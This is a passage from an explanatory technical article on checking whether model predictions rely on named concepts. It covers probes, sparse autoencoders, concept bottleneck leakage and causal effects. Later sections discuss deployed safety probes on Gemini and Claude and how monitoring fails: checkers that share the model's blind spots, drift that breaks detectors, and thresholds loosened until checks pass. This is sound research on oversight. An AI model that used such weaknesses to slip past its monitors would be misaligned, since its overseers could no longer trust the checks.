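About a third of the names failed the strict standard. Some were merely too narrow, such as "oil" for a concept that also responded to welfare protests and power shortages. Others were wrong, such as "politics" for a concept whose evidence included "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". Another concept's name included "anti-Muslim sentiment", but the phrases that most activated it were mostly crude sexual language, so a rule based on that name would have measured something else.

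The audit was automated too, so people might have accepted more or fewer names. The three passes agreed least on toxic comments, where a wrong name could matter most. A name that fits the strongest examples could still be wrong for the rest of the text, as with the melanoma classifier's neurons.

The concepts can be useful even without names. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a second set of gates, without using the names, to make the toxicity score less sensitive to which group a comment mentions. Swapping one group for another in the text then changed the score by 0.24 on average instead of 0.45, and F1 fell by about 0.01.

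### Linear probes

The concept layer changes how the model makes its prediction. A linear probe leaves the model alone and only reads its activations. It is a concept detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and developers train it on labelled examples, much as an analyst trains a concept activation vector. For a text with n tokens, the simplest version averages over the tokens:

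score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ w · x(j)

Here x(j) is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of weights. If the score is above a threshold, the software can block the request or send it for a closer look.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens works poorly for long prompts. Suppose ten harmful tokens in a row score 6 each and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.93, so a probe with a threshold of zero would not flag the prompt. The researchers' preferred design takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 6.

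The best probes tested made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% worked better still, although the margin of error was wide. The probe is so cheap because the language model has already computed the activations. By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%.

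### What deployed probes detect

Google and Anthropic use probes for safety rather than to check the reasons for a model's outputs. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings helped Google deploy probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, using about 1% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this work, reports that one version of the system refused 0.036% of production traffic, or about one request in 2,800.

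Like GAVEL's rules, these probes detect a topic or a harmful purpose, not the reason for an answer. The probes in the Gemini study run only on the user's prompt, before there is an answer to explain. Distinguishing an attacker's request from a defender's is hard because the two can look very similar, but doing so still only classifies the request.

A probe for gender wouldn't test the model's reasons either, because it would respond to the man and the woman in the nurse question whether or not gender affected the recommendation.

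Software for running probes on live models is also becoming easier to get. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) presents a free library for this and notes that most existing tools were built for offline research. A probe can run before each new token and stop the answer, or run alongside without delaying it. The owner can also set a time limit for the probe and choose whether the answer continues or stops if the probe exceeds it. Letting the answer continue keeps the service fast, but some answers go out unchecked.

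### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has chosen. Sparse autoencoders, which SAID and ANYBOTTLE apply to image networks, look for concepts without a list, by rebuilding a layer's activations from a few active features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

rebuilt activations = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

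Each feature has a direction d in the activations and a strength z, which is zero for most features on any given token, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖activations − rebuilt activations‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The autoencoder's training objective has two parts. The first rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly either from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4 for a total of 7, or from the third feature alone, with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature, which may represent something people can name.

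Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That is far too many features to name by hand, so language models do the naming too.

### Scoring the names of features

A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a description. Software then scores the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three such tests:

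- In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. This takes a lot of computation.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that contain a token that activates the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

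For a feature described as "words for size", a fuzzing test might mark "small" in one copy of "a small room" and "room" in another. A good description should lead the judge to accept the first marking and reject the second.

Heap and colleagues applied the randomisation test for saliency maps to these scores. A language model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features shouldn't have meaningful names. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on trained and random versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

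In the smallest model, the random versions had relatively low fuzzing scores, but in the largest, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word was represented differently every time. The scores then fell to nearly chance. The test therefore measures something, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the feature.

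This is probably because many features respond to a single word. Even a random network starts with the same numbers each time "small" appears, and its layers preserve enough of them for an autoencoder to detect the word. In one random model, the three passages that activated a feature most all contained "small", and the feature activated most at that word. The language model described the feature as responding to adjectives of size or the things they describe. An owner reading that description would think the model had a general concept of size.

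Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. They used entropy, which is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In the trained models, but not the random ones, entropy rose in later layers, where more abstract features are likely. Only trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A model's owner could therefore look for features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, though responding to many tokens doesn't prove that a feature is a useful concept.

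In a different test, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact but either fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept its directions close to random ones. The feature names from these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The small gap is weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than it seems, because one of the restrictions still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning.

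Their test on artificial data is more worrying for an explanation check. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, so they could easily miss a shortcut that affects only a few predictions.

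A concept label can also fit all the available evidence and still be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could respond to doctors or to men, and it would be impossible to tell which from that data. Only a neuron that responds to doctors would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their profession. Distinguishing the two would require testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

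A feature's name may also stop being accurate when the kind of text changes. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. An owner who checks a chatbot using feature names based on public web pages would need to test those names again on the chatbot's own conversations.

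## Does a passed check show that the prediction relied on the concept?

Most of the checks described so far measure whether a concept is present or encoded, and a prediction can pass them without relying on the concept at all. Take a toy wolf classifier with two yes-or-no inputs: x1 is 1 if the picture shows snow, and x2 is 1 if the animal has a wolf's muzzle. Each is 1 in half of the pictures, and the two agree in 95% of them. The classifier has a single activation, a copy of x1, and its wolf score is

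f(x1, x2) = x1

The owner wants wolf predictions to depend on the muzzle (x2) and trains a detector to read x2 from the activation. The detector can do no better than output the value of x1 (the snow), which matches x2 in 95% of pictures. Whenever the classifier predicts "wolf", the detector reports a muzzle, so every wolf prediction passes. Yet changing the muzzle without changing the snow doesn't affect the classifier's score.

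A detector that works on the picture itself would flag the 5% of wolf predictions with snow but no muzzle. The other 95% would still pass, although none of them depended on the muzzle. TCAV also fails here, giving the muzzle a score of 1. The network's only activation is x1, so the muzzle's concept vector points towards higher x1, and the wolf score rises in that direction for every picture. Agreement between two output layers that learn from the same labels, as in machine-checkable concepts, is no better evidence that a prediction relied on the concept.

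### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put a number on reliance:

causal concept effect = (average output with the concept set to present) − (average output with the concept set to absent)

To measure the causal effect, everything else in the pictures has to stay the same. In the toy model, pictures with a muzzle have an average wolf score of 0.95 and pictures without one have 0.05, a difference of 0.90. But the average score is 0.5 whether x2 is set to 1 or 0 in every picture, so the causal effect is zero.

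The same thing happened in a network that Goyal and colleagues trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The researchers redrew each test picture with the bar in the other colour, and the network gave the same answer, so colour had no causal effect. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. When the colours were evenly mixed in the training data, TCAV correctly rated colour as unimportant, which suggests that the correlation in the data caused the error.

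The causal concept effect is an average, so it suits an audit of the whole model. If adding snow raises the wolf score by 0.4 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though snow changes the score in every picture. To check a single prediction, software can compare the model's output for that picture before and after adding snow.

Even that comparison can miss a concept that matters. Suppose a classifier predicts "wolf" if it detects either snow or a muzzle, and a picture has both. Removing just one of them doesn't change the label, but removing both does.

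### Changing one concept and nothing else

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept on its own. That was easy for the bars, because the researchers drew them, and it is fairly easy in text, where the tests of stated reasons swapped the genders of two job applicants. It is harder in photographs. In the melanoma test, the red tint changed the lesion as well as the skin. Edits can also leave traces, such as a black patch or a blurred edge, that were absent from the network's training data and may themselves change its output.

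An image generator can make more natural changes. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and generates a new picture from a code and a concept label. They generated two pictures from the same code, one with the concept and one without, and compared the classifier's outputs.

The generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so it can learn the same correlations. If bicycles usually appear with cars, it may add a car when the analyst asks only for a bicycle. In the toy example, if a generator asked to add a muzzle also added snow in 30% of the pictures, the estimated effect of the muzzle would be 0.30 instead of zero. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their generator offers no guarantee, and they compared its estimates with exact effects where they could control the drawing.

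Changing the activations takes less computation because only the later layers have to run again. Kůr and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Occlusion removes one concept from the full set and measures how far the output falls. Insertion starts with no concepts, adds one, and measures how far the output rises. For the classifier that accepts either snow or a muzzle, occlusion gives both concepts a contribution of 0, and insertion gives both a contribution of 1. The two methods always agree if the calculation from concept values to output is linear.

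Changing activations is especially risky when two concepts share a direction. In the toy classifier, the muzzle and the snow have the same direction, so removing the "muzzle" from the activation also removes the snow. The wolf score then drops from 1 to 0, and the software reports that the muzzle determined the prediction.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models compute the label only from the concept scores, but they can still have this problem because they are prone to the task leakage described earlier. If a score carries extra information about the label, the stated concepts are not the whole reason for the prediction.

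Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used pictures of handwritten digits to show that a concept detector's score can carry information other than the concept. They removed all the fours and fives, then trained detectors for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two detector scores. Neither concept was present in any picture, so the true concept values were useless and the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

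The detectors had learned without the odd and even labels, so this was not a side effect of training everything together. A detector's score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look a little more like a four than others, and the second network could use these small differences to identify the digit.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present. A bottleneck model with only two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two reached only 0.875. The bottleneck model's scores for the two concepts also contained information about the third, which the explanation would not have shown.

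Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a hospital example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change that information, and the new recommendation could be wrong for reasons unrelated to grade.

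*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. One of its datasets has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true value of every concept was right only about 12% of the time. Bottleneck models that round each concept score to 0 or 1 were right 9% to 10% of the time, while those that pass on graded scores or longer lists of numbers were right 71% to 75%. All of these models detected the concepts with at least 98% accuracy. Most of the extra accuracy must therefore have come from information other than whether the listed concepts were present.

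### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a model's concept score reveals about the label than the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) ÷ H(y)

Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the label. I is the mutual information, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. With two equally common classes, H(y) is 1 bit, so if the true concept removes 0.2 bits of uncertainty and the model's score removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. The leakage for a whole model is the average over its concepts.

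Accuracy can't replace this measure. In one comparison, two models of simple drawn scenes got every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below a final layer trained on true values. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

The newest leakage test, from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026), compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept values with its accuracy when it gets the true ones. If accuracy drops with the true values, the model was relying on information outside the concept values. LF-CBM, which had done well with shuffled concept labels, leaked strongly. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test. But Parisini and colleagues point out that when concept values are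 replaced, a loss of accuracy proves leakage, while the absence of a loss doesn't rule it out.

A low CTL score is also weak evidence that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for a design called ECBM, compared with 0.052 to 0.108 for three others. ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't leak and its CTL is near zero. CTL also examines concepts one at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals.

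### Predictions that bypass the displayed concepts

Concept embedding models (CEMs) display one score per concept but pass a longer list of numbers for each to the final layer. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a CEM's accuracy the displayed scores can account for. The CEM identified 76.9% of birds correctly. A simple classifier given only the displayed scores identified 69.7%, a "bypass gap" of 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers trained the CEM with separate concept labels for each photograph instead of one set per species, the gap grew to 15.3 points.

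They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the beak for "curved beak". This changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, but the displayed concept score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. A check based on the displayed scores would therefore give nearly the same result whether or not the beak was blurred, even when the prediction changed.

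Saralajew and colleagues then built a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels and makes predictions from those scores alone. The scores now responded to blurring, but often to blurring of the wrong part of the bird. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. Training had used the same concept labels for every photograph of a species, so the model could recognise a species by its head and score the wing and tail concepts to match.

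The same weakness appeared when Alshami and colleagues tested six bottleneck models on bird pictures edited to replace one attribute with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the pictures.

Some leakage may be acceptable if the goal is accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some designs deliberately give the final layer a second path from the image, and that predictions can get much worse without it. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless when the concept list is incomplete, as long as developers know where the extra information comes from. But the rule in an explanation check doesn't cover any of this extra information. For example, a limit on the score for "snow" doesn't limit the effect that snow has on the prediction through the score for "muzzle".

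### Completeness

Completeness measures how much of a model's output software can recover from a set of concepts. In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved limits on how much can be lost. In their framework, an encoder turns a network's activations into concept values, and a decoder turns those values back into activations. The rest of the network then runs on the rebuilt activations. They prove that

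smallest possible error ≤ error of the rebuilt network ≤ L × error of the rebuilt activations

The smallest possible error is the error of the best possible function for predicting the original output from the concept values. L is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can magnify a change in the activations. If the rebuilt activations are typically off by 0.5 and L is 3, the outputs are typically off by at most 1.5, and if the activations are rebuilt exactly, the outputs are recovered exactly.

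The limits always held on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, but they were loose. The real error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier in the network. With a nonlinear decoder, though, the limit was hundreds to thousands of times the real error, which makes it nearly useless in practice. Kůr and colleagues also prove that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output of the rebuilt network when the decoder and the final layer are both linear.

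These guarantees concern typical errors over many inputs, so the error for one prediction can be much larger. The contributions also describe the rebuilt network, which may disagree with the deployed one. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean. For example, a set of "concepts" that merely copies the activations would be perfectly complete without explaining anything.

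Completeness can be high even when the prediction doesn't rely on the concept at all. In the toy model, software can recover 95% of the labels using only whether there is a muzzle, although the muzzle has no causal effect. Leakage raises completeness further, because the software can use everything in the concept scores, including information that isn't about the concepts.

Deleting concepts is a better test of what the final layer uses. Alshami and colleagues removed concepts from bottleneck models in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On the bird photographs, it fell fastest in the models that round their scores to 0 or 1. CEM was the least sensitive to deletion on all three datasets, which suggests that it spreads information about the label over many concepts. The test shows that the final layer relies on the scores named "beak" or "wing", but those scores may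 still depend on the bird's head.

### Concept directions that change

Methods that attach concepts to a trained network depend on each concept's direction in the activations, which can vary greatly with the example pictures used to find it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for 32 concepts on one scene-classification network, first with photographs from one collection and then with photographs from another. The resulting detectors worked well, with an average AUC above 85 out of 100. But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that averaged only about 0.08 and was −0.02 for "rock".

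Two accurate detectors for the same concept can disagree about whether it supports a class. Suppose pictures of rocks raise one activation for grey colour and another for rough texture. One collection of pictures may produce a detector that uses the colour, and another collection may produce one that uses the texture. If the class score rises with greyness and falls with roughness, the rock concept will seem to support the class with the first detector and count against it with the second.

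Other methods had the same problem. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with each collection, 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. They recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, bathtubs, countertops and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than a bathroom, so it is doubtful that the network identified the room by first recognising these objects. If a concept is easy to learn, the network could have used it in this way, but that doesn't prove that it did.

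Directions can also change between layers and between training runs. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) applied TCAV to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second recordings. Moving the activations towards "irregular timing", a defining feature of the condition, raised the score for atrial fibrillation in an early layer but lowered it in the middle layer.

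Jennah and colleagues then trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They built the concept vectors only from recordings without atrial fibrillation, so that a vector couldn't simply separate recordings with the condition from those without it. They tested three concepts at three layers, and four of the nine results reversed direction in at least one copy. They count three results as consistent, but their own rule requires a result to be statistically significant in the original network, and one of the three was not. Only two results qualify, both from the earliest layer they tested.

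Such reversals mean that an owner can't carry a TCAV result over to a retrained model, even if the design and training data are the same. A reversal doesn't prove that the original network's result was wrong, because two copies may really use a concept differently. Five copies of one small network also can't show how common these reversals are.

### ConceptSMILE, an automated audit

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) automated an audit of the concept scores themselves. The audit used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four collections, and covered three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about the same concepts.

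The software applies LIME's procedure to concept scores instead of class scores. It divides each photograph into about seven patches and makes 50 copies with different patches blacked out. It then trains a set of decision trees, called the surrogate, to predict how each concept score changes, whereas LIME uses a weighted sum. Copies that are more similar to the original count for more in the training.

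The audit has five measures. Fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the concept scores that the surrogate accounts for. Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence is missing and how far its score changes. The other three test whether the important patches match the real structures, whether the explanation stays the same when someone adds a date or a logo, and whether repeated runs agree.

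| Measure | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (average R²) | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | 0.14 to 0.66 | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| Accuracy of important patches | 41% to 92% | 57% to 65% |
| Overlap after adding a logo (1 = unchanged) | 0.25 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 1.00 |
| Largest standard deviation between runs | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The ranges cover the different concepts and collections. For the vision-language model, the accuracy figures come from only two collections because the published figures for the other two mostly repeat numbers from the fidelity results.

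The fit of 0.85 means that the surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation in the responses of MedSAM, the concept extractor, when patches were missing. The experiment included no diagnosis, so it can't show whether a diagnosis relied on lesions or blood vessels. To test that, the owner would have to run a diagnostic model on the altered photographs and record how its output changed. Mollapour and colleagues state that even high fidelity and faithfulness would not prove causation.

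A surrogate can fit the extractor's responses closely even when those responses come mostly from the wrong regions. For lesions in one collection, the surrogate's R² was 0.89, but its ranking of the patches had an AUC of only 0.18 against the real lesions, far worse than guessing. The audit also can't isolate a small lesion from the tissue around it, because it uses only about seven patches per photograph.

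Such audits may be hard to run on commercial models. Mollapour and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini but had to leave it out because their many altered retinal images appeared to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions.

### The cost of testing reliance

To support the claim that a wolf prediction relied on the muzzle, the owner has to change the muzzle, keep the rest of the picture the same, and see whether the label changes. The cheaper tests support weaker claims:

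| Test of one concept in one prediction | Extra computation | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the concept from the activations | Almost none | The activations encode the concept or something that goes with it |
| Measure the TCAV slope | One backward run | The class score responds to a tiny step in one direction |
| Remove the concept from the activations | One run of the later layers | The label depends on that direction, which other concepts may share |
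| Remove the concept from the picture | Making the edit and one full run | The prediction relied on the concept, if the edit changed nothing else |

Editing pictures to check every prediction is impractical. With 250,000 wildlife pictures a day and 18 concepts, the owner would have to make 4.5 million edited pictures a day and run the model on each one. Some of the edits would also change a second concept.

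If the owner removes the muzzle in a random sample of 300 wolf pictures that passed the check and the label changes every time, the owner can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such predictions would keep their label without the muzzle. At 22 seconds each, a person could inspect the 300 edits for unintended changes in less than two hours. The owner should also make an edit of the same size elsewhere in each picture, to find out how often the label changes just because the picture was edited. Inspecting both sets of edits would take just under four hours.

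## What can a high pass rate hide once the model is deployed?

Even if a check measures reliance correctly, its results can mislead people. Suppose a classifier makes a million predictions and 1% of them rest on a bad reason. The check catches 80% of these 10,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 false alarms, so only 14% of the 57,500 flags are correct. The other 942,500 predictions pass, including 2,000 that rest on a bad reason.

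Write b for the share of predictions with a bad reason, c for the share of those that the check catches, and f for the share of sound predictions that it flags. Then

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

With c at 80% and f at 5%, the results for a million predictions depend heavily on b:

| Predictions with a bad reason | Flags | Flags that are right | Bad reasons that pass | Coverage |
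|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125,000 | 64% | 20,000 | 87.5% |
| 1% | 57,500 | 14% | 2,000 | 94.3% |
| 0.1% | 50,750 | 1.6% | 200 | 94.9% |
| 0.01% | 50,075 | 0.2% | 20 | 95.0% |

When faults are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so coverage depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If coverage falls from 94.9% to 94.3%, bad reasons may have become ten times as common, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 5% to 5.7%. A check that flagged 57,500 predictions at random would also have 94.3% coverage, but it would pass about 9,400 of the 10,000 bad ones.

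The 80% catch rate is also generous. Hu and colleagues published a total of 16.3% for ordinary errors, and at that rate 8,370 of the 10,000 would pass. The owner of a deployed model can count the flags but usually doesn't know how common bad reasons are or how many of them the check catches.

### Shortcuts in the reference set

If the check catches 80% of 10,000 bad predictions, the 2,000 that pass are unlikely to be a random selection. The check might catch every bad prediction that rests on unfamiliar cues and miss every one that rests on a cue found throughout the reference set, such as the watermark on pictures of cartons. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because predictions that use the watermark are the most typical ones and would be the last to fail.

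Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in language datasets. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, which should require reading both. In some popular datasets, models could answer correctly from one sentence alone. If an owner took the reference set from the same data, a model that ignored one of the sentences would seem to be behaving normally. Researchers often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition, because ordinary test questions contain them too. Reference examples from a different source, such as another hospital or wildlife park, give the owner a better chance of noticing the shortcut.

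### Blind spots that the model and the checker share

A second model is a useful checker only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p₁ is 5%, p₂ is 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims, so the second model exposes 90% of the first one's mistakes. If ρ is 0.28, both accept 2.3%, and the second model exposes only 53%. If the second model repeats every mistake of the first, both accept 5%, and the second model exposes none.

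That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for linear probes, which read activations as many concept detectors do. They tested 15 open language models on five collections of true and false claims. Judged by their written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. With probes, the figure fell to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false.

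Choosing two models from different families did not consistently reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested a triage system with two AI agents, each wrong in just under 20% of cases. They were both wrong on the same case 13.4% of the time, compared with an expected 3.8% if their errors were independent, and 57% of the system's errors occurred where the agents agreed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

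Concept checks are especially vulnerable to this because their detectors often use the model's own activations or get their labels from a vision-language model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from vision-language models with experts' labels. On bird photographs, the best labelling model had precision and recall above 90%, so it was usually right when it reported a concept and found most of the concepts present. On simple drawn scenes, the best model barely exceeded 30% on both. CLIP also relies on backgrounds, so a check that uses it may accept water as evidence of a water bird.

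Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models label both claims true, they share an error. An owner could try the same test with opposite concepts, such as "day" and "night". The test misses cases where both models label the false claim true and the true claim false, and most mistakes by well-trained models are of this kind.

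### Drift that affects the model and the detectors together

Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, distinguish two ways a deployed model can become outdated. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a park buys new cameras. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, as when biologists split one species into two. ("Concept" here means the thing the model predicts, not a property such as stripes.) All 13 practitioners they interviewed thought a monitor should track data drift.

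Concept detectors are models too, so the same change can break them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) caused such a failure on purpose. They built concept bottleneck models that recommend blackjack moves from concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. One model learned from aces and sevens drawn in a different style from the standard deck. It got 96.4% of concepts right, compared with 99.8% for the normal model, but the share of correct moves fell from 98.9% to 81.3%.

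Average concept accuracy barely fell, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so "absent" is usually correct. A check that compares the move with the concepts could miss these errors. If the model misreads an ace, it computes its move from that misreading, so the wrong move still matches the concepts it reported.

Drift can raise or lower coverage, depending on the rule. Suppose new cameras take black-and-white pictures at night and the snow detector, trained on colour photographs, stops finding snow. A rule that limits snow then passes every wolf prediction, and coverage rises. If a muzzle detector fails in the same way, a rule that requires a muzzle flags every wolf prediction, and coverage falls. The owner should therefore investigate a sudden rise in coverage as carefully as a fall, track how often each concept appears, and regularly test the detectors on newly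 labelled pictures.

### Tuning the check until it passes

Teams can raise coverage without improving the model by loosening the threshold. Suppose a looser threshold in the opening example cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% and the share of bad reasons caught from 80% to 30%. Coverage rises from 94.3% to 99.2%, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 14% to 38%. Both figures improve, but the number of bad predictions that pass rises from 2,000 to 7,000.

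A company that did this would have little reason to publish it, but there is a milder example in research. Nanda and colleagues chose thresholds that let a reasonably large number of predictions pass, and on CIFAR-100 the resulting check passes a picture even if the detectors find no concepts in it.

Teams can also train the model until its concept scores satisfy the rules, but it may then learn to encode other information in those scores, which is the leakage problem again. Removing suspicious neurons can make predictions pass while a fault remains. After Dreyer and colleagues removed the neurons named for artefacts from their melanoma classifier, a rule about those neurons would have passed every prediction, although a red tint still misled the network. To prevent this, the owner can set the threshold in advance, using the missed-error rate on known faults, and keep some of those faults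 hidden from the team that trains the model.

### Do people trust explained or approved predictions too much?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error people make when they rely on automation. They follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A "passed" mark mainly risks causing the second kind, but most experiments have tested explanations rather than "passed" marks.

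The largest experiments with concepts are in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another identified two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. Participants saw either no AI output, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could change. These are their average accuracies:

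| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts reduced over-reliance on the model in the email task. When the model was wrong, people followed it in 45% of answers if they saw only the label, and in 32% if they also saw fixed concepts. That difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no significant difference on the model's errors in the sparrow task. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

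Readers can spot a mistake when the concepts don't fit the picture or the label. A check only passes predictions whose concepts fit the label, so readers have one less warning sign when a passed prediction is wrong.

Furby and colleagues found signs of over-reliance on a model among 12 people with dermatology expertise, who each diagnosed ten skin pictures. The model was right on 70% of the pictures. The experts agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time when they left its concepts unchanged, and with its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they edited a concept. But they chose when to edit, so they may have made edits because they already doubted the diagnosis. Experts who edited concepts were also about as accurate overall as those who never did.

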